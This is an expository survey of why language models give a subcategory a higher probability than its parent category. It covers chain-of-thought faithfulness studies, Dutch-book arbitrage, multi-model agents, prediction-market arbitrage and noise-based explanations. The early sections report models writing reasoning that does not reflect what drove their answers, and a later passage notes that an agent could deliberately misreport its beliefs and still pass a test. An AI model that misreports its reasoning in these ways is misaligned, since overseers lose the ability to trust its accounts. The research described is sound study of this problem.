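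In some cases the model may not have known the relevant fact, so its reasoning could not have reported it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* before or after the 1999 film *Taal*, depending on which order made the answer yes. When asked directly for the release date with thinking switched on, it gave years from 1987 to 2013. It mentioned uncertainty about the dates in its thinking in 32% of cases, but never in its final responses.

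**Switched arguments.** DeepSeek R1 compared Carson City in Nevada with Cape May County in New Jersey. When asked whether Carson City is farther north, it required the city to lie north of the county's northernmost point, and often answered no. For the reversed question it used the county's main latitude, and again answered no. Pairs like this are the best cases for the second view because the facts stay the same and only the standard changes, which different recall cannot explain. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed switched arguments without changed facts.

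Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that one Syrian place lies south of another, and then gave the opposite answer. Flips like this account for most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithful pairs when it ran without extended thinking. In such cases, the written reasoning clearly did not determine the answer, but it was not invented to justify the answer either, since it supports the opposite one.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for the lean towards yes or no inside Llama 3.3 70B before it had written any reasoning. They trained linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict how often the model answers yes to a given form of question. The best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation on question forms left out of its training. So the lean is partly present before the reasoning begins, as the second view predicts.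 Showing that it also causes the answers would require changing that internal activity and checking whether the answers change, which Arcuschin and colleagues leave to future work.

### The same design for a category and its subcategory

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a category and its subcategory, with written reasoning for both answers. The closest is the conjunction test that Imperatrice and colleagues gave to Jev, but Jev returns only probabilities, so there is no reasoning to compare.

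The most literal version would ask whether a German winner is more likely than a European one, and then reverse the question. This would not work well, because a yes to the first question breaks the containment rule on its own, a no to both is consistent if the two are equally likely, and naming both categories together draws attention to the fact that one contains the other.

A better test would ask for the two probabilities in separate sessions, many times each, and keep the pairs in which the average for Germany is clearly above the average for Europe. The tester could then compare the justifications. If the model lists three non-European bidders in one session and none in the other, its factual claims have changed. If it lists the same bidders both times but treats them as lowering the probability only when asked about Europe, its argument has changed. The tester would also need to use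 many tenders and countries to check for a general bias, such as higher probabilities for any question that names a single country.

The result is harder to interpret because a list of considerations rarely determines a probability, whereas in a reversed comparison the same two latitudes answer both questions. "The documents are in German" is a reason to raise the chance of a German win, but it is consistent with both 0.3 and 0.5. A model's justification may therefore accurately describe what it considered without determining the number. If the tester asked the model to estimate a chance for each bidder and add them up, the tester could check whether the final number follows from the reasoning.

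### Do stated probabilities guide choices?

The stated probability may also have little to do with what the model does. A containment violation shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that its stated probabilities don't accurately measure them, or both. Yamin and colleagues test the measurement by comparing stated probabilities with decisions from separate sessions, checking two conditions.

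The first is that the stated probability should contain everything relevant that the model has picked up about the outcome. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease, and in separate sessions diagnoses the disease in some of them. If 0.3 sums up what the model took from their records, the diagnosed patients should be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the decisions used information that the number left out. With A for the action, θ for the patient's true condition and p for the stated probability, the condition is

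I(A; θ | p) = 0,

which means that once p is known, the action carries no further information about the condition.

The second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should move towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. The tester does not need to know how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis, because the test checks whether any way of valuing the outcomes would fit the choices. Yamin and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, the model's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. This does not prove that the model believes those probabilities, and the researchers note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

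The test covered four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children) and used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though mostly by small margins. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Results were better on the second condition. Choices clearly followed the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly violated it in only one, Llama on fever.

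Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence. A patient's probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The language models' probabilities usually deviated from this rule by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the real data, and models that did well on the two conditions above did not necessarily do well on this one. So an incoherent probability can still guide a model's choices, and a containment violation alone is not evidence that the model's stated probabilities have no effect on them.

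*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a much larger gap between models' stated confidence and their choices. Models could often state their uncertainty accurately, but even when mistakes carried severe penalties, they acted as though there were almost no penalty. The two results are compatible because a model that ignores the penalties in its prompt fails a test that assumes those penalties, but may pass one that allows for any set of penalties. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites further work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to follow their own preferences instead of those the user specified. Smolin and Wilder conclude that a model does not necessarily decide by first producing its stated probability and then applying the rule in the prompt.

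"Faithful" has other meanings in this literature. In that title it means that decisions match stated confidence, and other papers call a confidence measure faithful when it tracks what the model believes. Neither meaning concerns the written reasoning, so a model could state its true degree of belief, act on it, and still write a misleading account of how it arrived at that belief.

### Evidence that would show unfaithfulness

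Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give three requirements for reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. Its steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on something outside it. The reasoning must also disclose all the important causes. They recommend that the steps be valid as well, but do not strictly require it, because a model can itself reason badly. An honest error therefore fails only the validity condition, which is optional.

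A counterfactual edit can show which condition failed, which a contradiction cannot. The tester changes one detail of the question and checks whether the answer changes. In experiments reviewed by Barez and colleagues, testers added a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. For the contract, the tester could remove the German documents from the tender. If the model gave them as the decisive reason but the number stays at 0.5, the stated reason did not affect the answer. If the model never mentioned them and the number drops to 0.2, the stated reasoning left out an important cause.

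Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) generalise this idea in *Position*. They describe a faithful chain of thought as one that agrees with the model's behaviour on related inputs, and say developers could also train for this agreement.

Tests that use edits need to be repeated as much as tests for contradictions do, because a single change of answer after an edit may be chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected maths problems that a model first got wrong, then got right when given a hint that its reasoning did not mention. When they reran the problems once without the hint, the model solved 59% of them.

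Reasoning that contradicts its own answer is more direct evidence, and a tester can find it without rerunning the test. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers to counting problems. In 434 of them, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Often the model had written no arithmetic or had endorsed a number that appeared before any counting. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, had a language model look for mismatches between reasoning and answers in safety tests, and it found them in 0% to 26% of responses, depending on the model and the test. The 26% figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied only a summary of its reasoning, so the summary may have caused some of the mismatches. Santano stresses that passing this check proves little, since reasoning invented after the fact can fit its answer perfectly.

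To show that a model broke its own standard, a tester can ask it to judge a step in its own reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues did this in a second experiment, on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, then wrote that it had examined the constraints and ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a new session, the same model judged that step invalid. A tester could likewise show a model its justification for 0.5 and ask whether it should have considered the non-European bidders. If the model answers yes, it has broken its own standard, though possibly by oversight.

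Automatic scores are of limited help. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled over a thousand chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. They had to rely on visible signs, such as skipped steps, because nobody can directly observe the model's reasoning. They judged the reasoning faithful in 189 of the 393 wrong answers, or just under half.

Angdembay and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could reproduce the experts' labels. They measured how often a method ranks an unfaithful chain above a faithful one, where 50% is chance. A language model acting as judge scored 83% when the answers were correct but only 68% when they were wrong. On wrong answers, none of the simpler scores, which are calculated from the reasoning steps and the model's answers, did detectably better than chance. A linear probe of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity did detectably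 better, at about 67%, but using one requires access to the model's internals. The weak results on wrong answers matter for contradictory pairs, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

One common score treats reasoning as faithful if deleting steps from it changes the answer. Across all the answers, this score ranked chains of reasoning correctly only 35% of the time. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can recover the answer without the missing step if it has solved the problem, but not if it has built a case for a given answer.

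In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps logically support each later step and the final answer. They then measure how much the rest of the reasoning still helps to predict the answer once the supporting steps are known. If it does help, the answer depends on the reasoning in ways the stated logic does not show. On maths and multi-step questions, this hidden dependence was consistently higher when the model was less certain of its answer, but it was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. If the same holds for forecasts, which are uncertain by nature, written reasoning will be a poorer guide to a model's probabilities than to its answers on questions it can settle.

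## Third view: inconsistent probabilities can be exploited

On the third view, the money someone can lose by acting on 0.5 and 0.3 matters more than how the model arrived at those numbers. Suppose a company lets the model set prices for bets on the signalling contract. Each unit pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the company buys or sells any amount at the model's probability. A bettor who knows nothing about railways can then make a risk-free profit.

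The bettor buys half a unit of "a European company wins" at 0.3, for 0.15, and sells half a unit of "a German company wins" at 0.5, for 0.25. This leaves the bettor with 0.10 before anyone opens the tenders.

| Winner | Cash from the two trades | Received on "European" | Paid out on "German" | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A German company | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Another European company | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
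| A non-European company | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The guaranteed profit is 0.10 per unit of total stake, half the gap between the two probabilities. The bettor can't raise this profit by staking unequal amounts. Selling more of "German" than they buy of "European" would cost them money if a German company won, and buying more of "European" would waste money if no European company won. For any subcategory with probability a whose parent has a lower probability b, the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake is (a − b)/2.

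### De Finetti's theorem and the linear program

In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that covers every kind of incoherence. A finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.) One direction is easy to see. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, every bet has an average gain of zero under that distribution. Every combination of bets therefore also averages zero, so it cannot make a profit in every outcome.

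Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure of incoherence. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake meaning that they sell the bet. The arbitrage profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

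The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible. Without the limit on total stakes, they could double the profit by doubling every bet. Since the gains are linear in the stakes, a computer can find the best bets by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints.

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. It equals the smallest d such that changing each probability by at most d can make them coherent. In the contract example d is 0.10, because moving both numbers to 0.4 closes the gap and no smaller change would. The bettor cannot guarantee more than d, because coherent prices allow no guaranteed profit and the model's prices are better for the bettor by at most d per unit staked. A duality argument shows that the bettor can always guarantee the full d.

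One consequence is that the same gap yields less profit when it involves more events. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two exclusive events but 0.8167 to the event that one or the other would happen. The gap is 0.0334, and the bettor has to spread the stake over three bets, so the profit is about 0.011. Profits from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable. (Other measures, including one based on logarithmic scores, weigh gaps differently.)

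### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar needed events whose logical relations were certain, so they built them from stock returns. They drew 100 cases, each a stock on one date between August and December 2025. For each case, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "below 0" or "not between 0 and 1", and many of these events contain others. The model answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places. Including the variations described below, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

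The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. A containment gap of 0.4 percentage points would give the same profit. The profit reached 0.01 in only 6 of the 100 cases, but rounding could account for at most 0.00005, so even this model was measurably incoherent. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times higher. Rating a subcategory 40 percentage points above its parent would give the same profit.

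Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the newer models may have seen the returns in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

A low profit can also come from overconfidence, because a forecaster who is certain of a single outcome is perfectly coherent. Small models are sometimes nearly this certain. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found almost no typical incoherence in a 7-billion-parameter model when it answered related questions in the same format, but most of its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

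Questions that link several events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall, the bettor's average profit rose by 0.0024. Part of this rise was inevitable, because adding events gives the bettor more bets to choose from and can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of eight events each. In the linked sets, four joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events. In the other sets, the joint events were spread out and did not add up to any particular event. The linked sets still gave a higher profit, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for a similar design with two days.

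The prompt also affected coherence. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen into each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count these frequencies itself made it much less coherent. Adding a current headline about the company also increased incoherence, as did most of the seven irrelevant remarks from the person asking, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way". The remarks with the largest effects were an expression of optimism and an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could increase the profit tenfold.

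A remark repeated in every prompt can make the answers inconsistent with one another, possibly because the model moves every answer towards the number it has just read. If the model would otherwise give 0.3 to a rise and 0.7 to no rise, the guess of 70% could move the first answer to 0.4 and leave the second unchanged, so the two would add up to 1.1.

Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give consistent probabilities for these events, but doesn't when asked one question at a time. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. So random variation is not the main source of this model's incoherence on these questions.

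The study covers one subject, and Andrews and Sarkar tested different prompts on only one model. The profit also combines every kind of incoherence among the 14 events, so we can't tell from it how often a model rated a narrower range as more probable than a wider one containing it.

### Agents made of several models

An agent that combines several models can violate containment even if none of them does. Suppose a procurement agent sends the question about German companies to a model that monitors the German trade press, and the question about European companies to a model that monitors EU tenders. The first returns 0.5 and the second 0.3. Each model gave only one probability, so neither is inconsistent, but a bettor can exploit the agent as before.

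*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup in 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1. A bettor who sold a quarter-unit bet on each sector at those probabilities would collect 0.625, pay out 0.25 whichever sector won, and keep 0.375.

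Kotawala proves that when a system sends each question to one component, coherent components guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical rule connects questions sent to different components. Averaging every component's answer to each question would also preserve coherence, but it requires many more model calls.

To find out how often the problem occurs, Kotawala had four models forecast sets of linked questions and adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent. Kotawala then randomly assigned each question to one of the models and combined the assigned answers, so any remaining incoherence came from mixing models. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of the sets of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, 66% of the pairs of an event and its opposite, 43% of the sets with "or" and 33% of the sets with "and". The 33% figure is the closest to a containment test, but it also includes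 cases in which "A and B" got too low a probability.

Stronger models reduced the size of the incoherence more than its frequency. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98% of the sets of exclusive outcomes were still incoherent, but their average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072. (Kotawala uses straight-line distance instead of the largest single change.) Showing each model the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' answers also helped, but left some incoherence in every set. A strong reasoning model that could repeatedly consult the others produced no incoherent answers in 200 attempts. It needed nearly seven calls per question, whereas coherent adjustment needs only one call per question and a short calculation.

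Kotawala also estimated what the incoherence would have cost on 1,770 bets with known outcomes. The simplest bettor divides their money among the outcomes in proportion to the agent's probabilities. Using adjusted probabilities instead would have raised this bettor's average log payoff by 0.115. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, the increase was 0.168, equivalent to putting about 18% more money on the winner in a typical bet.

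Two more careful betting strategies, which make the probabilities coherent before using them, gained only 0.006 on the same 1,252 bets, and the confidence interval included zero. So most of the loss came from using the agent's probabilities without adjusting them. The losses were concentrated in the most incoherent sets, and the more coherent half of the bets showed no measurable loss. These losses are the difference between betting on the raw probabilities and betting on the adjusted ones. They are not a Dutch book, because no opponent had a guaranteed profit.

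### Objections to the Dutch book argument

Philosophers have used de Finetti's theorem to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational. An obvious objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that an incoherent person can decline to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. They could even profit. If someone sold the forecaster a bet on "European" at 0.3 and bought one on "German" from them at 0.5, the forecaster would be guaranteed to make money. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book.

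Hájek answers that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person can then also profit from a careless opponent, for example by buying both sides of a bet at a discount. But only an incoherent person might accept a set of bets that loses in every outcome, so incoherence has a disadvantage without a matching advantage.

The argument also assumes what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, that someone who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus, and who might reasonably take either of two $2 bets but not both. De Finetti limited the stakes to avoid such problems, and others measure the bets by their value to the person instead of in money. Even then, the argument has to assume that the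 value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values.

This objection is weaker when a model prices bets automatically. A model that sets each price in a separate session never evaluates the bets as a package. If the company accepts both bets, the gains and losses add up in its accounts.

A different reply, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the sure loss only reveals an existing inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the contract example, a ticket on a European win pays out whenever a ticket on a German win does, and sometimes when the German ticket does not. The model values the European ticket less, which is a mistake whether or not anyone offers a bet.

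David Christensen tried to remove the betting from the argument by claiming that incoherent beliefs justify treating certain bets as fair when they can't all be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that beliefs justify bets only in combination with preferences, so the fault may not lie in the beliefs alone. It concludes that the argument shows a defect in how someone evaluates options, provided their beliefs guide those evaluations as the argument assumes. The experiments by Smolin and Wilder and by Yamin and colleagues suggest that strong language models' beliefs mostly do guide their evaluations this way, so the argument applies reasonably well to them.

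The argument seems harshest when the incoherence is hard to notice. Someone who gives a proven theorem a probability below 1 is incoherent by the strict standard, and a bettor who knows the proof could take their money. But it would be strange to call them irrational for not knowing a difficult proof.

### Bettors with limited time

Computers have a similar limit, because the linear program needs a constraint for every possible outcome. Four days of returns in four ranges give a manageable 256 outcomes, but thirty days give more than 10¹⁸. Some problems have a structure that makes listing every outcome unnecessary, but Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the bettor may combine only a fixed number of claims, however, the check takes polynomial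 time.

We can therefore rank forecasters by how many bets someone needs to exploit them. The earlier model gives 0.2 each to a German winner, a French winner and a winner from elsewhere in Europe, but only 0.3 to a European winner. A bettor limited to two bets cannot exploit it, because every pair of these answers is consistent. With three bets, the bettor can buy "European" and sell "German" and "French" for a guaranteed profit of 0.033. Also selling "elsewhere in Europe" raises the profit to 0.075.

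*Logical induction* is a theory of reasoning that builds this limit into its definition. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) treat a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices that change from day to day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner meets the definition, roughly, if no trader that runs in polynomial time and has a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits over time. The reasoner may be incoherent for a while, and traders may make some money from it, as long as their profits stay limited.

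*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a computer program can meet this standard. For any given trader, there are prices at which that trader has no reason to trade. Each day, the program adds more traders to a combined "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade, so that none of the traders in it can exploit the program indefinitely.

Even this lenient standard rules out a forecaster that keeps violating containment. If a model gave a German winner a probability of 0.5 and a European winner 0.3 on every new contract, a trader could repeat the same two bets and gain at least 0.10 each time. The trader would only need to know that Germany is in Europe and subtract one number from the other. A forecaster that violated containment only occasionally, or soon corrected the violation, could still meet the standard.

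Finding containment pairs in ordinary text is harder than betting on them. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to look for logical links among 46,360 pairs of betting markets on the 2024 US elections. The model classified 1,576 pairs as dependent. After an automatic check and a manual review, only 13 met the researchers' definition of a pair that traders could exploit.

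### Has anyone made money this way?

No one seems to have documented a guaranteed profit from a language model's inconsistent forecasts, though a trader who had found a way to make one would have little reason to publish it. No one could trade on the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, so the profits they report are only measures of incoherence. The closest evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Observers often read the prices as probabilities. These prices come from many traders instead of one model, but they can violate the same rules.

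Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made about $39.6 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, in the year to April 2025. Nearly all of it came from bets within a single market, such as buying both "yes" and "no" for less than $1 in total. Only about $95,000 came from logically linked markets. They counted markets as linked only if a set of outcomes in one exactly matched a set in the other, so an ordinary pair of a subcategory and its parent category would not have qualified.

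*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examines real containment pairs. A basketball team that wins by more than a given margin also wins the game, so "wins by more than the margin" should never cost more than "wins". When it does, a trader can buy "the favourite wins" and "the favourite does not win by more than the margin" for less than $1 in total. The pair pays $2 if the favourite wins narrowly and $1 otherwise. This trade has the same structure as the contract example, with a big win replacing a German winner and a narrow win replacing another European one.

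Across 173 games in early 2026, Cheng and colleagues found 290 episodes in which a trader could have done this. Almost all occurred during play, mostly in the final minutes. The median duration was 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1%. In 77% of the episodes, the average amount available was about 15 shares, so a typical profit would have been around 15 cents. None of the episodes led to the $2 payout. So real markets do violate containment, but usually too briefly and on too small a scale for traders to earn much.

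The larger estimate from Saguillo and colleagues also depends on what counts as arbitrage. They treated a trader's purchases within about an hour as one position and allowed the trader to leave out unlikely outcomes, so some of the profits were not strictly guaranteed. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) counted only trades where someone bought every outcome within ten minutes, or used a Polymarket conversion tool within seconds of buying the shares. It also excluded trades between "yes" and "no" in a single market. For the same year, it found $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier figure.

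Gebele and colleagues also show why an inconsistency can last even when traders know about it. Polymarket lets traders immediately exchange certain combinations of "no" shares for cash and "yes" shares, but not the reverse. To profit in the reverse direction, traders usually have to buy every outcome and leave their money tied up until the result. Order-book data from spring 2026 contain 36 episodes of inconsistent prices in the direction the exchange allows and 2,098 in the other. This fits the idea that traders correct prices mainly when they can collect the profit quickly, although the data do not establish the cause.

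A trader could exploit a language model in this way only if the model offered prices on both claims, kept them open long enough to trade, and accepted bets of more than a few dollars. A chatbot that answers separate users' questions does none of this. A company that let a model set prices automatically across many related markets could meet all three conditions, and if the model kept making the same mistake, traders could keep profiting until someone corrected it.

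## Fourth view: the violation comes from noise, wording or ambiguous labels

On the fourth view, many containment violations occur even though the model has sensible probabilities for both claims, because something goes wrong between those probabilities and the printed numbers. The answers may vary at random, the model may answer a different question from the one the tester meant, or training may have led it to answer the same question differently in different settings. On this view, traders often could not keep exploiting a violation, because the model would not keep making the same mistake.

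### How often chance alone breaks the rule

Suppose that, without noise, a model would give a German winner a probability of 0.30 and a European winner 0.32, which satisfies the containment rule. Its actual answers vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two independent answers then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The true gap of 0.02 is about 0.28 standard deviations, so if the noise is normally distributed, about 39% of pairs break the rule by chance.

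A tester who tried a thousand pairs like this would record about 390 violations, with an average size of 5 percentage points, even though the underlying judgments were coherent. Averaging five answers to each question would lower the violation rate from 39% to 26%, and averaging 25 would lower it to 8%.

Large violations are harder to explain by noise. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a violation of at least 0.2 would occur in about one in a thousand pairs. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it would occur in about 15% of them. So the argument depends on how noisy the model is. GPT-OSS-120B has little noise of this sort, since it almost always gave the same answer when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question.

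But repeating a prompt doesn't show how much the answer varies with wording. A model might answer 0.30 every time to one wording of a question and 0.38 every time to another. This variation is rewording noise, and the incoherence left after averaging it out is persistent incoherence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measures persistent incoherence separately in seven current models.

### Noise in memory

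In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts use noise to explain why people's probabilities break the rules. They assume that people estimate an event's probability by counting how many remembered episodes contain it. For each episode, there is a small probability d of misreading it, either by counting an event that did not happen or by missing one that did. If the true share of episodes is P, the average estimate is

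(1 − 2d)P + d.

Misreading pulls estimates towards 0.5, because a rare event has many absences to misread and few occurrences. If d is 0.1, the average estimates for the German and European winners become 0.340 and 0.356. A violation occurs when

(1 − 2d)[P(E) − P(G)] < e(G) − e(E),

where e(G) and e(E) are the random errors in the two answers. The left side is now 0.016 instead of 0.02, so with the same standard deviation as before, the share of violations rises slightly, to 41%. It can never exceed 50%, the value it reaches when the two probabilities are equal. The average estimates always satisfy the containment rule, because both go through the same formula and stay in the same order.

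But average estimates can still break the sum rule. Suppose a German winner, a French winner and a winner from elsewhere in Europe each have a probability of 0.1, so a European winner has a probability of 0.3. If d is 0.1, the average estimates for the three parts are 0.18 each, or 0.54 in total, while the average estimate for Europe is 0.34. In general, the average estimates for n exclusive parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole. So this kind of noise could still be the cause if the parts add up to too much after a tester averages thousands of answers.

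The main evidence for the model comes from combinations of estimates in which the pull should cancel out. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Noise distorts all four estimates, but two are added and two are subtracted, so the distortions should largely cancel. In two experiments, people's individual estimates were biased, yet this expression averaged very close to zero. Costello and Watts argue that if people relied on rules of thumb, their errors would have no reason to cancel so closely. Later studies found that the cancellation is imperfect, with small but predictable deviations for particular pairs of events.

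Noise can also explain errors that resemblance does not. Costello and Watts describe experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people made conjunction errors about imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotype, and about statements whose two halves described different people.

The Linda problem is harder for Costello and Watts's noise model to explain, because error rates above 80% are well over the model's 50% limit. Costello and Watts reply that other features of the problem inflate the rate. A later version of their theory removes the limit by allowing more noise in questions that contain "and" or "or".

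### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull towards 0.5 as a sensible response to limited evidence. They assume that a person remembers or imagines N cases and finds the event in S of them. Reporting S/N would be rash when N is small. Someone who could recall one similar tender, which a German company won, would have to call another German win certain. Instead, the person combines the cases with a prior belief that favours neither high nor low probabilities, a Beta(β, β) distribution, and reports

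(S + β)/(N + 2β).

With β at 1, a single German win out of one gives 2/3. Over many sets of cases, the average answer is

[N/(N + 2β)]P + β/(N + 2β).

This is the formula of Costello and Watts with d equal to β/(N + 2β), so we cannot distinguish the two theories by average answers about simple events. The theories differ in the purpose of the pull, which in the Bayesian sampler makes estimates from a few cases more accurate but also incoherent.

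The Bayesian sampler's average answers can also break the containment rule. Checking whether a case meets two conditions takes more work than checking one, so Zhu and colleagues assume the sampler may use fewer cases, N′, when the question contains "and". Suppose a German company has a 0.10 chance of winning and a 0.08 chance of winning and finishing on time, and β is 1. With eight cases for the simple event, the average answer is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1, or 0.18. With three cases for the combination, it is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.2, or about 0.25. Because the combination has the higher average, collecting more answers won't remove the violation.

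For likely events, the effect goes the other way. If the true probabilities are 0.90 and 0.88, the average answers are 0.82 and about 0.73, and the rule holds by a wider margin than it should.

The theory doesn't obviously explain why a German winner would get a higher average probability than a European one, since neither question contains "and". If anything, it may take longer to decide whether a company is European than whether it is German. "European" would then get fewer cases and a stronger pull towards 0.5, which would raise its probability whenever it is below 0.5.

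In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues asked students to estimate the chances of various kinds of weather in England. The Bayesian sampler was the best-fitting model for the average answers of 40 of 59 students in one experiment and 52 of 84 in the other. The results were mixed when the researchers fitted individual answers instead of averages.

### The first tests on language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths applied these theories to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A but not B" and "B but not A". They then combined the answers into eight expressions that should all equal zero.

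Both theories predict that the average of each expression depends on how many more plus signs than minus signs it has. The expression above has two of each, so it should average zero. By contrast,

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

has one extra plus sign and should average d, while expressions with two extra plus signs should average 2d. The models' answers followed this pattern, as people's do. Larger models deviated less from zero, but none was fully coherent.

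Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times. The Bayesian sampler predicts that the variance of repeated answers is

[N/(N + 2β)²] P(1 − P),

which is greatest when P is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. All four models showed this inverted U. Larger models varied less and gave more extreme averages, as if they drew more samples and relied less on a prior.

These results support the fourth view only in part. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern in the eight expressions, with averages of 0, 0.5 and 1. The pattern therefore shows that answers are pulled towards the middle, but it doesn't show that the model has coherent underlying probabilities. The pull also doesn't come mainly from random choice of words, because incoherence was only slightly lower when Zhu and Griffiths set the models to give their most likely answer every time.

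They conjecture that learning to predict text amounts to implicit Bayesian inference about the event, so a model's answer already includes a prior. This assumes that the order of the text does not matter, which they acknowledge may not hold for individual tokens.

A follow-up by Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on 480 dice events and their opposites, whose true probabilities are known. Each pair of probabilities should sum to 1. When the model was asked about the two events separately and had to give quick, intuitive answers, the sums were off by 0.14 on average. When both questions were in one prompt and the model could reason first, the average error was effectively zero, and the answers were also more accurate. The experiment does not show which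 of the two changes helped, because they were made together.

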